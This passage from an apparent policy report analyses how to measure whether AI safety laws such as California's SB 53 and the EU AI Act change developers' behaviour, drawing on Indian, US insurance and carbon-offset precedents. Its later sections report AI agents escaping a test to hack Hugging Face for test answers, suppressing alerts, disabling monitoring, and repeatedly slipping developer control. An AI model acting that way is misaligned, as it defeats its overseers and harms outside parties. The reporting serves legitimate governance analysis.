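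Other developers have moved in the same direction. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (July 2026) reported that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. Axios also noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that each of the three leading developers has "walked back or worked around" its own commitments in the past two years. It gives no examples (OpenAI's disputed 20% compute pledge would be an obvious candidate), so readers can't check the claim or tell whether ARI and the institute are counting the same events.

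Anthropic was therefore right that voluntary commitments would weaken, but it is much less clear that SB 53 prevents this. The law can make a developer publish a framework and a report on each new model, but companies have mostly weakened the promises in their frameworks, and the law lets them decide what to promise. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would probably have kept publishing frameworks anyway, since the number of published policies was rising before the law took effect. The lock-in effect is likely to be larger at Meta and xAI, and larger for publishing model reports promptly than for publishing frameworks.

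### Ways to estimate the effect

#### Before and after key dates

If developers changed their practice because of SB 53, the changes should come soon after the bill was introduced, amended, signed or took effect, and should concern subjects that the law covers. Before measuring a change, the analyst has to project the earlier trend forward. Suppose a developer's testing fell from six weeks to five in the year before the bill, and was still five weeks a year later. If it would otherwise have fallen to four, the bill added a week of testing, which a simple before-and-after comparison would miss.

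A few model releases a year are too few to establish such a trend with confidence. Other events, such as the start of the EU's duties in August 2025, also make it hard to isolate the rule's effect.

#### Covered and uncovered developers

An analyst can also compare the change at developers that a law covers with the change at developers it doesn't:

effect = (change at covered developers) − (change at uncovered developers)

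If testing time falls by one week at developers covered by the rule and by two weeks at those not covered, the estimated effect of the rule is −1 − (−2), or one extra week of testing. This estimate is valid only if testing time would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the rule.

The Transparency Index suggests that large developers and companies outside SB 53 would not have changed in parallel without the law. Between 2024 and 2025, the scores of the five large developers in the table fell by 11 points on average. The Index scored four other companies in both years, and SB 53 probably covers none of them, because their models use too little training compute. IBM rose by 31 points and Writer by 16, while Mistral fell by 37 and AI21 Labs fell slightly, so their average hardly changed. Comparing the two groups would therefore attribute a drop of about 11 points to SB 53,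 even though it had not yet taken effect. Testing a comparison on a period before the law could have worked is an easy way to check whether it is reliable.

Uncovered developers may also react to the law, either by copying the frameworks of larger rivals or by releasing their own models first while those rivals do the extra testing. If a law adds two weeks of testing at covered developers and uncovered developers respond by adding one week, comparing the two groups gives an effect of one week instead of two.

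#### State start dates

In many fields, researchers compare states that adopt a law early with states that adopt it late. This works poorly for frontier AI because the state laws cover the same few companies, and a new framework or model usually reaches every state at once.

The start dates are still useful for duties that differ between states. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents begins in January 2027, and Illinois's audit requirement begins a year later. If developers report incidents faster from January 2027 but do nothing new about audits until 2028, the timing suggests that the laws caused the changes, rather than a general change in attitude. Incident reports are confidential, so only the states could check whether reporting became faster.

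#### The repeal of federal reporting duties

A repeal can be more informative than a new law because researchers can then observe what developers do without the rule. *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, a newsletter article, reports that President Trump revoked federal reporting requirements on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The requirements came from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which had made developers tell the government about their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. If the requirements had been binding, developers should have given the government less information after that date.

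The companies made these reports privately, so outsiders can't measure the change. The timing also complicates the comparison, because Wiener had introduced SB 53 only 13 days earlier, and a developer might have kept its reporting procedures in case California required something similar.

CSIS reports that in 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI had already done. This suggests that some sharing would continue without a legal duty. But the government was also applying pressure that year, and a company may volunteer for testing to avoid stricter intervention. According to ARI, in June the government effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 temporarily.

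#### Internal documents

A developer's own files are the most direct evidence of its plans. If a release calendar from December 2024 set aside two weeks for testing a model, and the developer tested it for four weeks after a four-week minimum took effect, the calendar is good evidence that the law added two weeks of testing. Staffing requests and earlier drafts of a framework could serve the same purpose.

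Outsiders usually see such files only through a lawsuit, a regulator's request or an employee who comes forward. Documents written before anyone proposed the rule are more reliable, because a company that expects an investigation will be careful about what it writes down. Public explanations, such as Anthropic's post on its revised policy, are easier to get but less reliable, because companies write them for an audience.

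#### Lobbying positions

A company's position on each clause of a bill is better evidence of what it would have done without the rule than its position on the whole bill. If a developer accepts the duty to publish a framework but fights to keep its internal-use assessments confidential, it probably expected to publish the framework anyway, but not the assessments. The amendments to SB 53 show which clauses were contested, although an analyst would need to find out who asked for each amendment.

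Public statements are an incomplete record of developers' opposition to a rule, because a company can leave public opposition to a trade association. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that neither OpenAI nor Meta publicly opposed SB 53, while technology lobbying groups did. But Tran listed both companies among those that lobbied against it.

Private lobbying may be more revealing. *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order* claims that Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk spoke to Trump shortly before the White House cancelled the signing of an order on voluntary reviews of new models. If the account is accurate, the heads of Meta and xAI may have thought that even a voluntary review would burden their companies. But the account comes from a single newsletter, and a conversation with the president is weak evidence of what either man wanted.

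#### Forecasts made in advance

Before a vote, an analyst can ask forecasters what a developer will do if a bill passes and what it will do if the bill fails. Suppose they predict five weeks of testing with the law and four without it. If the bill passes and the developer tests for five weeks, the first forecast was right, which is some reason to trust the second. The estimated effect of the law is then one extra week of testing.

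A world in which a bill passes may differ from one in which it fails in ways other than the law itself. Congress is more likely to act after a serious incident, and the same incident would make developers more careful even without a law. Forecasters should therefore say what they expect if the bill fails by a single vote, so that the two worlds are as similar as possible.

Congress will have to start again on the FRONTIER Act in 2027, which gives forecasters time to record their predictions. Those predictions must be specific enough to score. Anthropic's warning about growing incentives to cut back named no developer, practice or date, so nobody can say exactly how accurate it was.

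### The problem of few developers

Even a well-chosen comparison includes very few companies. Suppose a law covers three developers and leaves out three similar ones. After it takes effect, testing time changes by +1, 0 and −1 weeks at the covered developers, and by −2, −3 and −4 weeks at the others. Every covered developer does better than every uncovered one, but this could be luck.

A permutation test measures how likely a result at least this large would be if the law had no effect. In that case, the six developers' changes would have been the same whichever of them the law covered, so the labels "covered" and "uncovered" would be arbitrary. The analyst reassigns the labels in every possible way and counts how often the covered group leads by at least as much as it actually did. There are 20 ways to choose three developers out of six, and only the actual grouping produces a lead that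 large. The p-value, the probability of such a result by chance, is therefore 1/20, or 5%.

With six developers in two equal groups, the lowest possible p-value is 5%, however large the law's effect. This assumes a one-sided test, in which the analyst looks only for an improvement. If the analyst would also have reported a result in which the covered developers did worse, the lowest possible value doubles to 10%.

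The evidence also weakens quickly when the groups overlap. If the covered developers had changed by +1, 0 and −2 weeks and the others by −1, −3 and −4, two of the 20 arrangements would produce a gap at least as large. Two developers swapping places in the ranking would therefore raise the p-value from 5% to 10%.

| Covered developers | Uncovered developers | Possible arrangements | Lowest one-sided p-value |
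|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 1/20 (5%) |
| 4 | 4 | 70 | 1/70 (1.4%) |
| 3 | 6 | 84 | 1/84 (1.2%) |
| 5 | 5 | 252 | 1/252 (0.4%) |

Adding uncovered companies lowers the limit even if the law still covers only three. But the additional companies are likely to be smaller, foreign or in a different business, which makes them a worse comparison. Adding more models from the same companies helps less than it seems to, because one developer's models all follow the same policy and so are far from independent observations.

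Testing many requirements separately also makes a false positive likely. If SB 53 had no effect on any of its 33 requirements, and the results for each were independent, there would be an 82% chance (1 − 0.95³³) that at least one would show a perfect split between three covered and three uncovered developers. An analyst should choose one or two requirements to test before looking at the data.

The test also assumes that any three of the six developers were equally likely to be covered. Real laws cover the largest developers, which differ from the others in many ways. Rost, who compared six AI governance arrangements, similarly acknowledged that six cases can be used to identify patterns but not to draw conclusions about causes.

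Even a small sample can provide useful evidence of whether a law worked. Suppose an analyst initially thinks the law is equally likely to have worked or to have done nothing, and expects a perfect split 60% of the time if it worked. If luck alone would produce a perfect split 5% of the time, seeing one raises the probability that the law worked to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05), or 92%. With four developers on each side, the probability would be 98%. But if large developers would often have kept up their testing better than small ones anyway, so that a perfect split would appear 30% of the time without the law, the probability is only 67%. The analyst would therefore learn more from finding comparable developers, or one candid planning document, than from adding another pair of companies.

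## How minimum-spending and offset rules performed in other industries

Researchers can't test a spending floor statistically in frontier AI, because there are too few developers and no audited safety accounts. Similar rules in other industries have applied to hundreds or thousands of firms, and the records are much better. Large Indian companies had to spend 2% of their profits on social causes or explain why they hadn't. US health insurers have to spend at least 80% or 85% of premiums on medical care. Under a United Nations carbon-offset programme, companies had to show that they would not have built a project without the subsidy.

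### India's 2% rule

Section 135 of India's Companies Act 2013 took effect in the financial year that ended in March 2015. It covered any company with a net profit above 50 million rupees (about $770,000 at the time), or with large sales or net worth. Each company had to set up a board committee on corporate social responsibility and spend 2% of its average profit over the previous three years on social causes, or explain why it had spent less. The government listed eligible causes, such as education, health and the environment, and excluded normal business spending and anything meant to benefit employees.

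*The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2016) compared nearly 4,000 listed companies above and below the thresholds from 2012 to 2015. It estimated that the rule made covered companies about 33 percentage points more likely to report any social spending. But most companies did not have to disclose this spending before 2015, and the study counted missing figures as zero, so some of the increase may be old spending that companies reported for the first time.

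The data are better for the 100 largest companies, because the securities regulator had made them disclose their social spending a year before the rule took effect. Fifty-five of them made a profit and published complete figures in both years.

| Spending before the rule | Companies | Share of profit, 2014 | Share of profit, 2015 | Total, 2014 | Total, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 45 | 0.8% | 1.5% | 14.1 billion rupees | 22.6 billion rupees |
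| 2% or more | 10 | 2.7% | 2.2% | 16.4 billion rupees | 13.0 billion rupees |

Total spending by the 55 companies rose by about 16%. But the ten high spenders cut theirs, which cancelled 40% of the increase at the other 45.

In theory, a minimum has no effect on a company that already exceeds it. Dharmapala and Khanna's model predicted this for companies already above 2%, but the ten companies in that group cut their spending. A return to normal after an unusually generous 2014 probably doesn't fully explain the cuts. If it did, companies between 1% and 2% should also have cut their spending, since they were somewhat above the typical level of 1%, but they raised it by about 0.4 percentage points. Many companies also ended up at almost exactly 2% in 2015, which would be unlikely without the rule.

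This is good evidence that 2% became a target, but weak evidence of how much the rule reduced spending by the highest spenders. There were only ten of them, the comparison covers two years, and no large companies were exempt from the rule to serve as a control group. A later book chapter, *India and Its Corporate Social Responsibility Mandate* (2019), claims that a growing number of companies were spending above 2%. Both could be true, since the number of companies above 2% can grow while the highest spenders cut back.

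#### How a floor becomes a target

Dharmapala and Khanna suggest that some companies had used social spending to stand out. Suppose responsible companies spend 4% and the rest spend nothing. Once the law makes the rest spend 2%, a responsible company might have to spend 8% to look as different as before. It may decide this costs too much and spend 2% like everyone else. The figure in the law may also become the normal amount to spend, and managers who gave out of conviction may lose some motivation when giving becomes a duty.

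All of this could happen at an AI developer. A company that recruits staff and wins customers by being more careful than its rivals would stand out less if every rival could say it met the legal standard. A finance director could also cite the legal minimum when refusing to give a safety team more compute.

The loss could be worse in AI because a few companies do most of the spending. Suppose one developer has an R&D budget of $12 billion and spends 15% of it on safety, while two others have budgets of $4 billion each and spend 5%. A 10% floor makes the two smaller developers add $0.4 billion between them. If the large one responds by dropping from 15% to 10%, it cuts $0.6 billion, and total safety spending falls by $0.2 billion. The floor lowers the total whenever the large developer cuts its share below about 11.7%.

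The comparison with India is limited because charity is peripheral to most businesses, whereas some safety work protects a developer's product. A developer that already spends heavily on safety would therefore have more reason to continue than an Indian company that gave heavily to charity. The Indian rule was also softer than the floors proposed for AI. Of 53 large companies with usable data, only about a third spent 2% or more in the first year, and nearly all the others gave an explanation instead. These explanations were often thin, with some companies writing that the requirement was new or that they had not found enough worthy causes in time. An AI developer could as easily give a similar explanation, such as a shortage of good safety researchers.

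India's three-year average would also work badly in an industry that grows as quickly as AI. If a developer's R&D budget triples every year, the average of its previous three budgets is only 16% of the current one. A 10% floor calculated on that average would require the developer to spend 1.6% of its current budget on safety.

### The 80% rule for US health insurers

A health insurer's medical loss ratio is the share of premiums it spends on medical claims. Since 2011, the Affordable Care Act has required a ratio of at least 80% for insurance sold to individuals and small employers, and 85% for large employers. An insurer that collects $100 from individual customers and spends $79 on their care has to refund $1.

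Most insurers already met the minimum or were nonprofits, which the rule exempted. Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2018), in *Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance*, averaged each insurer's ratios over the five years before the rule. They found that 54 of 179 insurers in the individual market were below the minimum, as were 94 of 395 in the group market, which serves employers. These counts understate the rule's importance, because 52% of customers in the individual market had plans with ratios below 80% in 2010. A count of AI developers could mislead in the same way if the only developer below a minimum did most of the industry's research.

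Many states already had minimum ratios but enforced them poorly. Even in states that required 75% or more, over 40% of individual customers were in plans below the requirement in 2010. State officials had used insurers' cost forecasts to approve premium increases and did not enforce the minimum against what insurers later spent, whereas the federal refunds depend on actual results.

#### Meeting the ratio by spending more

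An insurer can raise its ratio by charging customers less or by paying more in claims. Cicala and his co-authors compared insurers that had been below the minimum with the others, before and after the rule took effect. In the individual market, the ratios of insurers that had been below the minimum rose by 7.3 percentage points more than would otherwise be expected, nearly closing their average gap of about eight points. They did this mostly by paying more in claims. Their claims per customer were about 5% higher than expected in 2011 and 11% higher by 2013, while premiums showed no lasting change. In the group market, claims rose by about 2%, though that estimate is imprecise.

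An example shows why lower premiums were unattractive. Suppose an insurer collects $100 and pays $73 in claims, leaving $27 for administration and profit.

| Response to an 80% minimum | Premium | Claims | Refund | Left for the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before the rule) | $100 | $73 | — | $27 |
| Pay the refund | $100 | $73 | $7 | $20 |
| Cut the premium | $91.25 | $73 | — | $18.25 |
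| Let claims rise | $100 | $80 | — | $20 |
| Raise both | $110 | $88 | — | $22 |

The insurer keeps $20 whether it pays $80 in claims or pays $73 and refunds $7. Bargaining with hospitals to save that $7 would therefore cost the insurer money and earn it nothing. If customers will accept a higher premium, the insurer earns more when premiums and claims both rise, because it keeps 20% of a larger sum.

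Insurers may have offered more generous coverage or paid hospitals more for the same care, so the extra claims were not necessarily waste. Cicala and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right. They found that insurers had little scope to relabel other spending as care. The law lets insurers count spending on better care, such as programmes to prevent hospital readmissions, toward the minimum, but this came to only about 1% of premiums.

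#### The same trick with chips

A developer could meet a safety-spending floor by raising the recorded cost of its safety work. Suppose the safety team uses 8% of a developer's chip-hours. If the developer gives the team chips rented at short notice, which cost twice as much per hour as the chips other teams use, safety's share of compute spending rises to 14.8%, although the team can run no more experiments.

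Relabelling would be even easier, and a developer would probably try it first. An insurer's claims are mostly payments to outside doctors and hospitals, which it reports to regulators in a standard format. A developer's safety spending has no agreed accounting category and goes largely to its own staff and chips, so an auditor would have few outside invoices to check.

The insurance study also shows that a rule's effect is hard to measure precisely. Its main estimates for the individual market use 184 insurers over nine years, but the 95% range for the average increase in claims still runs from about 1% to 13%. A study of only five AI developers is unlikely to produce a precise estimate.

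### Carbon offsets and projects that needed no help

A legislator worried about relabelling might count only safety spending that a developer would not have made without the law. Carbon-offset programmes have used a similar test for years. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, created by the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, a polluter in a rich country can emit an extra tonne of carbon dioxide if it buys a credit from a project in a developing country that avoids a tonne. The project has to be *additional*, meaning that nobody would have built it without the money from credits. If the credit comes from a wind farm that a company would have built anyway, nothing offsets the polluter's extra tonne.

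Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025), in *Do carbon offsets offset carbon?*, estimated that at least 52% of the credits approved for Indian wind farms went to projects that companies would very likely have built anyway. They compared pairs of wind farms in the same state and year, one with credits and one without, which let them avoid estimating any project's profits. If the farm with credits was larger, in a windier place and closer to the electricity grid, it should have been more profitable. Since a company built the worse farm without credits, the better one presumably did not need them either.

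For example, a 91.8-megawatt wind farm at Jangi, in Gujarat, received credits in 2011. That year another company finished a wind farm ten miles away at Surajbari without credits. The Surajbari farm had a capacity of only 7.5 megawatts, was expected to yield about 5% less power per megawatt, and was three miles farther from the nearest substation. Out of 476 Indian wind farms registered for credits, Calel and colleagues found 257 (54%) that were larger, had a higher expected yield per megawatt, and were closer to a substation than an unsubsidised farm.

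The 52% estimate is presented as a lower bound, because a project may have needed no help even if there was no worse unsubsidised one nearby to compare it with. This holds only if the farms with credits did not face hidden costs, for example from trouble with local landowners. The share fell to 30% when only wind farms in the same district and year were compared, and to 13% within the same village and year. Part of this drop is unavoidable, since many villages have no unsubsidised wind farm to compare. But the 52% figure depends on how similar two farms in the same state are.

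The programme's choices look poor even compared with random selection. Calel and his co-authors simulated a lottery for the subsidies among wind farms built in the same state and year. In more than 99% of draws, the lottery gave fewer credits than the programme did to projects that plainly did not need them.

#### Why the paper tests failed

Three bodies checked each application: a government authority in the host country, an accredited private evaluator and the programme's executive board. For renewable energy projects, they compared the expected rate of return with a benchmark. A project passed if its expected return was below the benchmark without credits but above it with them.

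If the benchmark is 12% and a company forecasts a return of 11% without credits and 13% with them, the project passes. But if the company privately expects slightly more wind and a return of 12.5% without credits, the project should fail, and officials have no way of knowing. Applications often left out the data behind such calculations, and officials could not verify even complete applications. The test also assumed that little renewable energy would be built without credits, at a time when India's wind industry was starting to grow quickly.

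Officials' incentives made the problem worse. Indian authorities wanted the projects that contributed most to the country's development goals. These tended to be large wind farms in good locations, which were also the most likely to make money without help. The executive board had limited resources and faced political obstacles to rejecting projects that host countries submitted.

Rapid growth caused a different failure in China. VoxDev's *Paying to pollute* (2025) reports research by Chen, Ryan and Xu on Chinese manufacturers that sold credits under the same programme, mostly for energy-saving equipment. The companies had forecast that their emissions would fall by 20%, but emissions rose by 49% over four years, compared with 25% at companies whose applications the board rejected. The researchers attributed about 70% of the rise to fast-growing companies being more likely to take part, and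 the rest to companies using their more efficient equipment to expand production.

#### Additional safety spending

Like the wind companies, AI developers would have an advantage over a regulator because only they know their plans. A developer that spends 6% of its R&D budget on safety could claim that it would have cut this to 3% without the law, and ask for credit for the difference. Competition makes the claim plausible, and a regulator would struggle to confirm or reject it.

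When a developer is growing, a routine increase in safety spending can also look like extra effort. The developer can truthfully announce that its safety spending rose by 50% in a year when its R&D budget doubled.

The wind-farm method might occasionally help. If a small developer that the law doesn't cover runs a certain biological-weapons test before each release, a much richer developer can't easily argue that it runs the same test only because of the law. But the method worked in India because there were 1,346 wind farms and a few measurable features largely determined how profitable each would be. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and their safety decisions depend on things outsiders can't measure, such as whom the chief executive listens to.

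A law might also let developers meet part of a spending minimum by paying for research at universities or nonprofits. This would be easier to audit than internal spending, because the money leaves the company. It could still add nothing if the developer paid for projects that a charitable donor was about to fund. A regulator that approved only the most impressive proposals would make this more likely.

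### Drafting a spending floor

The three cases support these choices:

- **Settle the definition before the percentage.** India's exclusion of normal business spending is a useful model, because it would keep out work that a developer needs anyway to sell its product.
- **Audit actual spending.** An auditor should check the year's records rather than the developer's forecasts, and charge every team the same price for an equivalent chip-hour.
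- **Use the current year's R&D budget as the base.** Averaging over several years would make the floor trivial for a fast-growing developer.
- **Ask what the money bought.** If developers also report the tests they ran and the chip-hours their safety teams used, a regulator can tell when costs have risen but the amount of work has not.
- **Give no credit for claims about what would have happened.** Evaluators can study the law's additional effect later, but a developer's compliance should not depend on its own account of it.
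- **Protect the effort of developers already above the floor.** They should publish their safety share every year and explain any fall, even if they still exceed the minimum.

A stricter way to keep high spenders from cutting back would be to give each developer its own minimum. For example, the law could require the higher of 10% and nine-tenths of the developer's average share over the past three years, so a developer that had averaged 15% could not go below 13.5%. But a developer would then hesitate to spend more on a single difficult project, because that would raise its minimum for years. Companies that expected such a law would also have a reason to keep their share low until it passed, unless legislators based the first minimum on years before they introduced the bill. A duty to explain cuts avoids most of these problems, but it should require figures and reasons that an auditor can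 check, or developers' explanations will be as thin as those of the Indian companies.

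## Reading developers' behaviour after a rule takes effect

AI developers' behaviour may show signs that a safety rule has had an effect, much as Indian companies' social spending did when it clustered at 2%, but each kind of sign can also have another explanation.

| Sign that a rule binds | Innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Practice changes at the legal date | An incident or another law came at the same time | Did practices that the rule doesn't mention change too? |
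| Results gather just above the minimum | Legislators copied the minimum from common practice | Was the cluster there before anyone proposed the rule? |
| Developers delay releases | The model wasn't ready, or chips were short | Is the delay limited to places where the rule applies? |
| Developers seek exemptions | They object to paperwork, or fear stricter rules later | Does practice weaken once they get the exemption? |
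| Developers breach the rule | The wording was unclear, or someone made a mistake | Does the developer then change its practice, or only the wording? |

A delay is easiest to interpret when it affects one market. If a model reaches American customers in March and European customers in June, a European rule is a likely cause. If the model is late in every market, it was probably unfinished.

Clusters of reports just before a deadline are harder to interpret. If a developer sends California its incident reports on days 13, 14 and 14 of the 15 allowed, it may be waiting for the deadline, or a proper investigation may take two weeks. From January 2027, New York's 72-hour limit will help to distinguish these explanations, because a developer that can send New York a full report on day three doesn't need two weeks for California's.

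A breach shows that a developer did less than the rule required, but the rule may still have led it to do more than it otherwise would have. For example, a developer that would have tested for three weeks might test for six because a law requires eight. The developer is in breach, but the law has added three weeks of testing.

A lock-in effect produces none of these signs, because nothing changes for an outsider to see.

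### SB 53's first year

Anthropic published its compliance framework for California's SB 53 before the law took effect on 1 January 2026. The framework's timing and stated purpose leave little doubt that the law prompted it. The law's effect on Anthropic's practice is much harder to see, because the company already had its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI published its framework for the state laws months later, on the day of a vote in Illinois, so the timing doesn't suggest that SB 53's start date prompted it. In February, OpenAI's relevant document was still its older Preparedness Framework, which led to the first prominent accusation that a developer had broken SB 53.

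#### The accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. Nolan (2026) set out both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. Sam Altman had said the model was the first to reach the framework's "high" level of cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that this level required extra protection against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have added this protection before release.

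OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model also had long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently over long periods. It had tested GPT-5.3-Codex and concluded that the model lacked this ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model.

If the framework required the safeguards for any model at the high level, OpenAI broke it regardless of the model's autonomy. If autonomy was also a condition, OpenAI's compliance depends on how autonomous the model was, which OpenAI admits it has no definitive way to measure. It relied on indirect tests and its experts' judgment. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

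SB 53's exemption for good-faith statements would probably help OpenAI only in part. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law's ban on misleading statements does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. This could protect OpenAI's public assurance that it complied, but it would not excuse a failure to follow the framework.

The episode is weak evidence on whether SB 53 binds. OpenAI released the model without the disputed safeguards, and the only visible change was an explanation in the safety report, which the company might have written anyway. Comparing the Preparedness Framework with OpenAI's later framework for the state laws would show whether the company kept, narrowed or dropped the disputed requirement.

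The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No penalty under SB 53 has become public since.

#### The Hugging Face attack

The law's limits became clearer in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a cybersecurity test, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Mission Local reported that about 700 AI agents took part, essentially to steal the answers to the test.

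It also reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Of the law's four categories of incident, only the one for models that deceive their developers doesn't require actual harm. That category excludes behaviour that a test was designed to provoke. KQED explained that OpenAI had told the models to hack but had not told them to break into another company's servers. Even if the exclusion didn't apply, the deception would have counted only if it showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

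A later disclosure may fit the deception category better. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If this showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, OpenAI had 15 days to tell the state. Outsiders can't find out whether OpenAI reported it, because the reports to the state are confidential.

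California has not yet published any figures on the reports it has received. Legislators may learn more than the public will from the anonymised summaries, because the statute lets the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services send the reports to legislators.

After the attack, Fortune (2026) quoted two critics, the founder of the Midas Project and a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, who both thought the unreleased OpenAI model had reached the "critical" cybersecurity level in OpenAI's framework. The lawyer pointed out that the framework requires safeguards at this level before development can continue. OpenAI's internal records would help settle this if they show when the company knew how capable the model was and what training it did afterwards.

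#### Requests to strengthen the law

OpenAI responded to the attack by asking California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential data.

OpenAI's support for the amendment doesn't prove that the new requirement would leave its practice unchanged. OpenAI had already promised stronger monitoring after the attack, so the amendment might add little to its costs while forcing its rivals to strengthen their monitoring too. But it might also stop OpenAI from cutting the monitoring once public attention moved on.

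Governor Newsom went further in September, when he ordered state agencies to recommend ways to widen incident reporting and require outside evaluators (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, his expert panel proposed that developers report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and that the state be able to order an emergency shutdown (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Newsom wanted legislation passed before he left office, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. SB 53 may therefore have its largest effect through amendments prompted by an incident that it did not require anyone to report.

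#### The state's lawsuit

On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit alleges public nuisance and violations of California's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute on business conduct. Press accounts mention no separate claim under SB 53, but the Unfair Competition Law covers illegal business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could support a claim under that law.

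California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping. *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports his office as saying that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents at least 80 times during testing. The office also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI responded that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI company has found. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

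The suit matters for measuring the effect of SB 53, California's frontier AI statute, because nuisance and consumer law would apply to developers even without it. If Bonta wins an order requiring OpenAI to improve its monitoring, general law will have required something that SB 53 may not.

### EU enforcement

The EU's duties on developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. A developer that meets a duty only after that date is probably responding to enforcement, because the duty itself had already applied for a year.

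The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set of requests covered safety and security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

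Those 30 companies offer a better statistical test than the handful that SB 53 covers. If most of them publish summaries within six months of the requests, after publishing none in the previous year, enforcement is probably the reason. An analyst should first exclude companies that were already preparing a summary or had good reason to think the duty did not apply to them. The result would show the effect of enforcing a disclosure duty, and might not apply to expensive safety work.

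The safety requests have progressed further for OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient. If their later replies included information they had chosen not to volunteer, the requests changed their behaviour to that extent. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies, possibly before the end of the month. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

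The companies may have a strong defence, because the AI Act exempts some research activities and the escapes happened during internal tests. But KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) notes that Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks from developing them. If the exemption covers these tests, the law required much less of the companies than the Commission seems to think.

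The Commission has not yet fined anyone over these incidents. It can also go further than fines and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The same article reports that the Commission fined Google €890 million in July for breaking another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, and that in September Google changed its search results so that they no longer favoured its other services. The timing suggests that enforcement worked. The evidence would be stronger if Google made the change only in Europe.

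### What breaking a rule costs

SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is about 0.006% of Anthropic's revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion is about $138 million.

The maximum EU fine rises with a company's revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and 3% of that is almost $1 billion. If the Commission bases a 2027 fine on the company's 2026 revenue, the maximum will be at least seven times what it would have been a year earlier.

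Developers also have to consider how likely they are to pay:

expected penalty = chance of detection and punishment × fine

Suppose complying with a rule would delay a developer's release by two weeks and cost it $110 million, as in the earlier example about testing. If the developer cares only about the fine, it will comply when the expected penalty is more than $110 million.

| Maximum fine | Expected penalty at a 10% chance | Chance needed to deter the breach |
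|---|---|---|
| SB 53: $1 million | $0.1 million | Impossible with one violation |
| EU, on 2025 revenue: $138 million | $13.8 million | 80% |
| EU, on nine months of 2026 revenue: $997 million | $99.7 million | 11% |

The chances of a fine would need to be higher in practice, because regulators may not impose the maximum for a first breach. Under SB 53, the state would need to prove 110 separate violations for the fines to match the cost of the delay.

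Detection is also uncertain. Hugging Face found the intrusion itself, and OpenAI connected it to its own tests only days later, according to KQED. A breach that harms nobody outside the company may become known only if an employee reports it. In October, three OpenAI researchers said that the company had fired them and that fear was holding back safety work, according to KSL. OpenAI replied that the researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information. SB 53 protects whistleblowers from retaliation, but employees who doubt that protection will be less likely to report a breach.

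#### Customers and reputation

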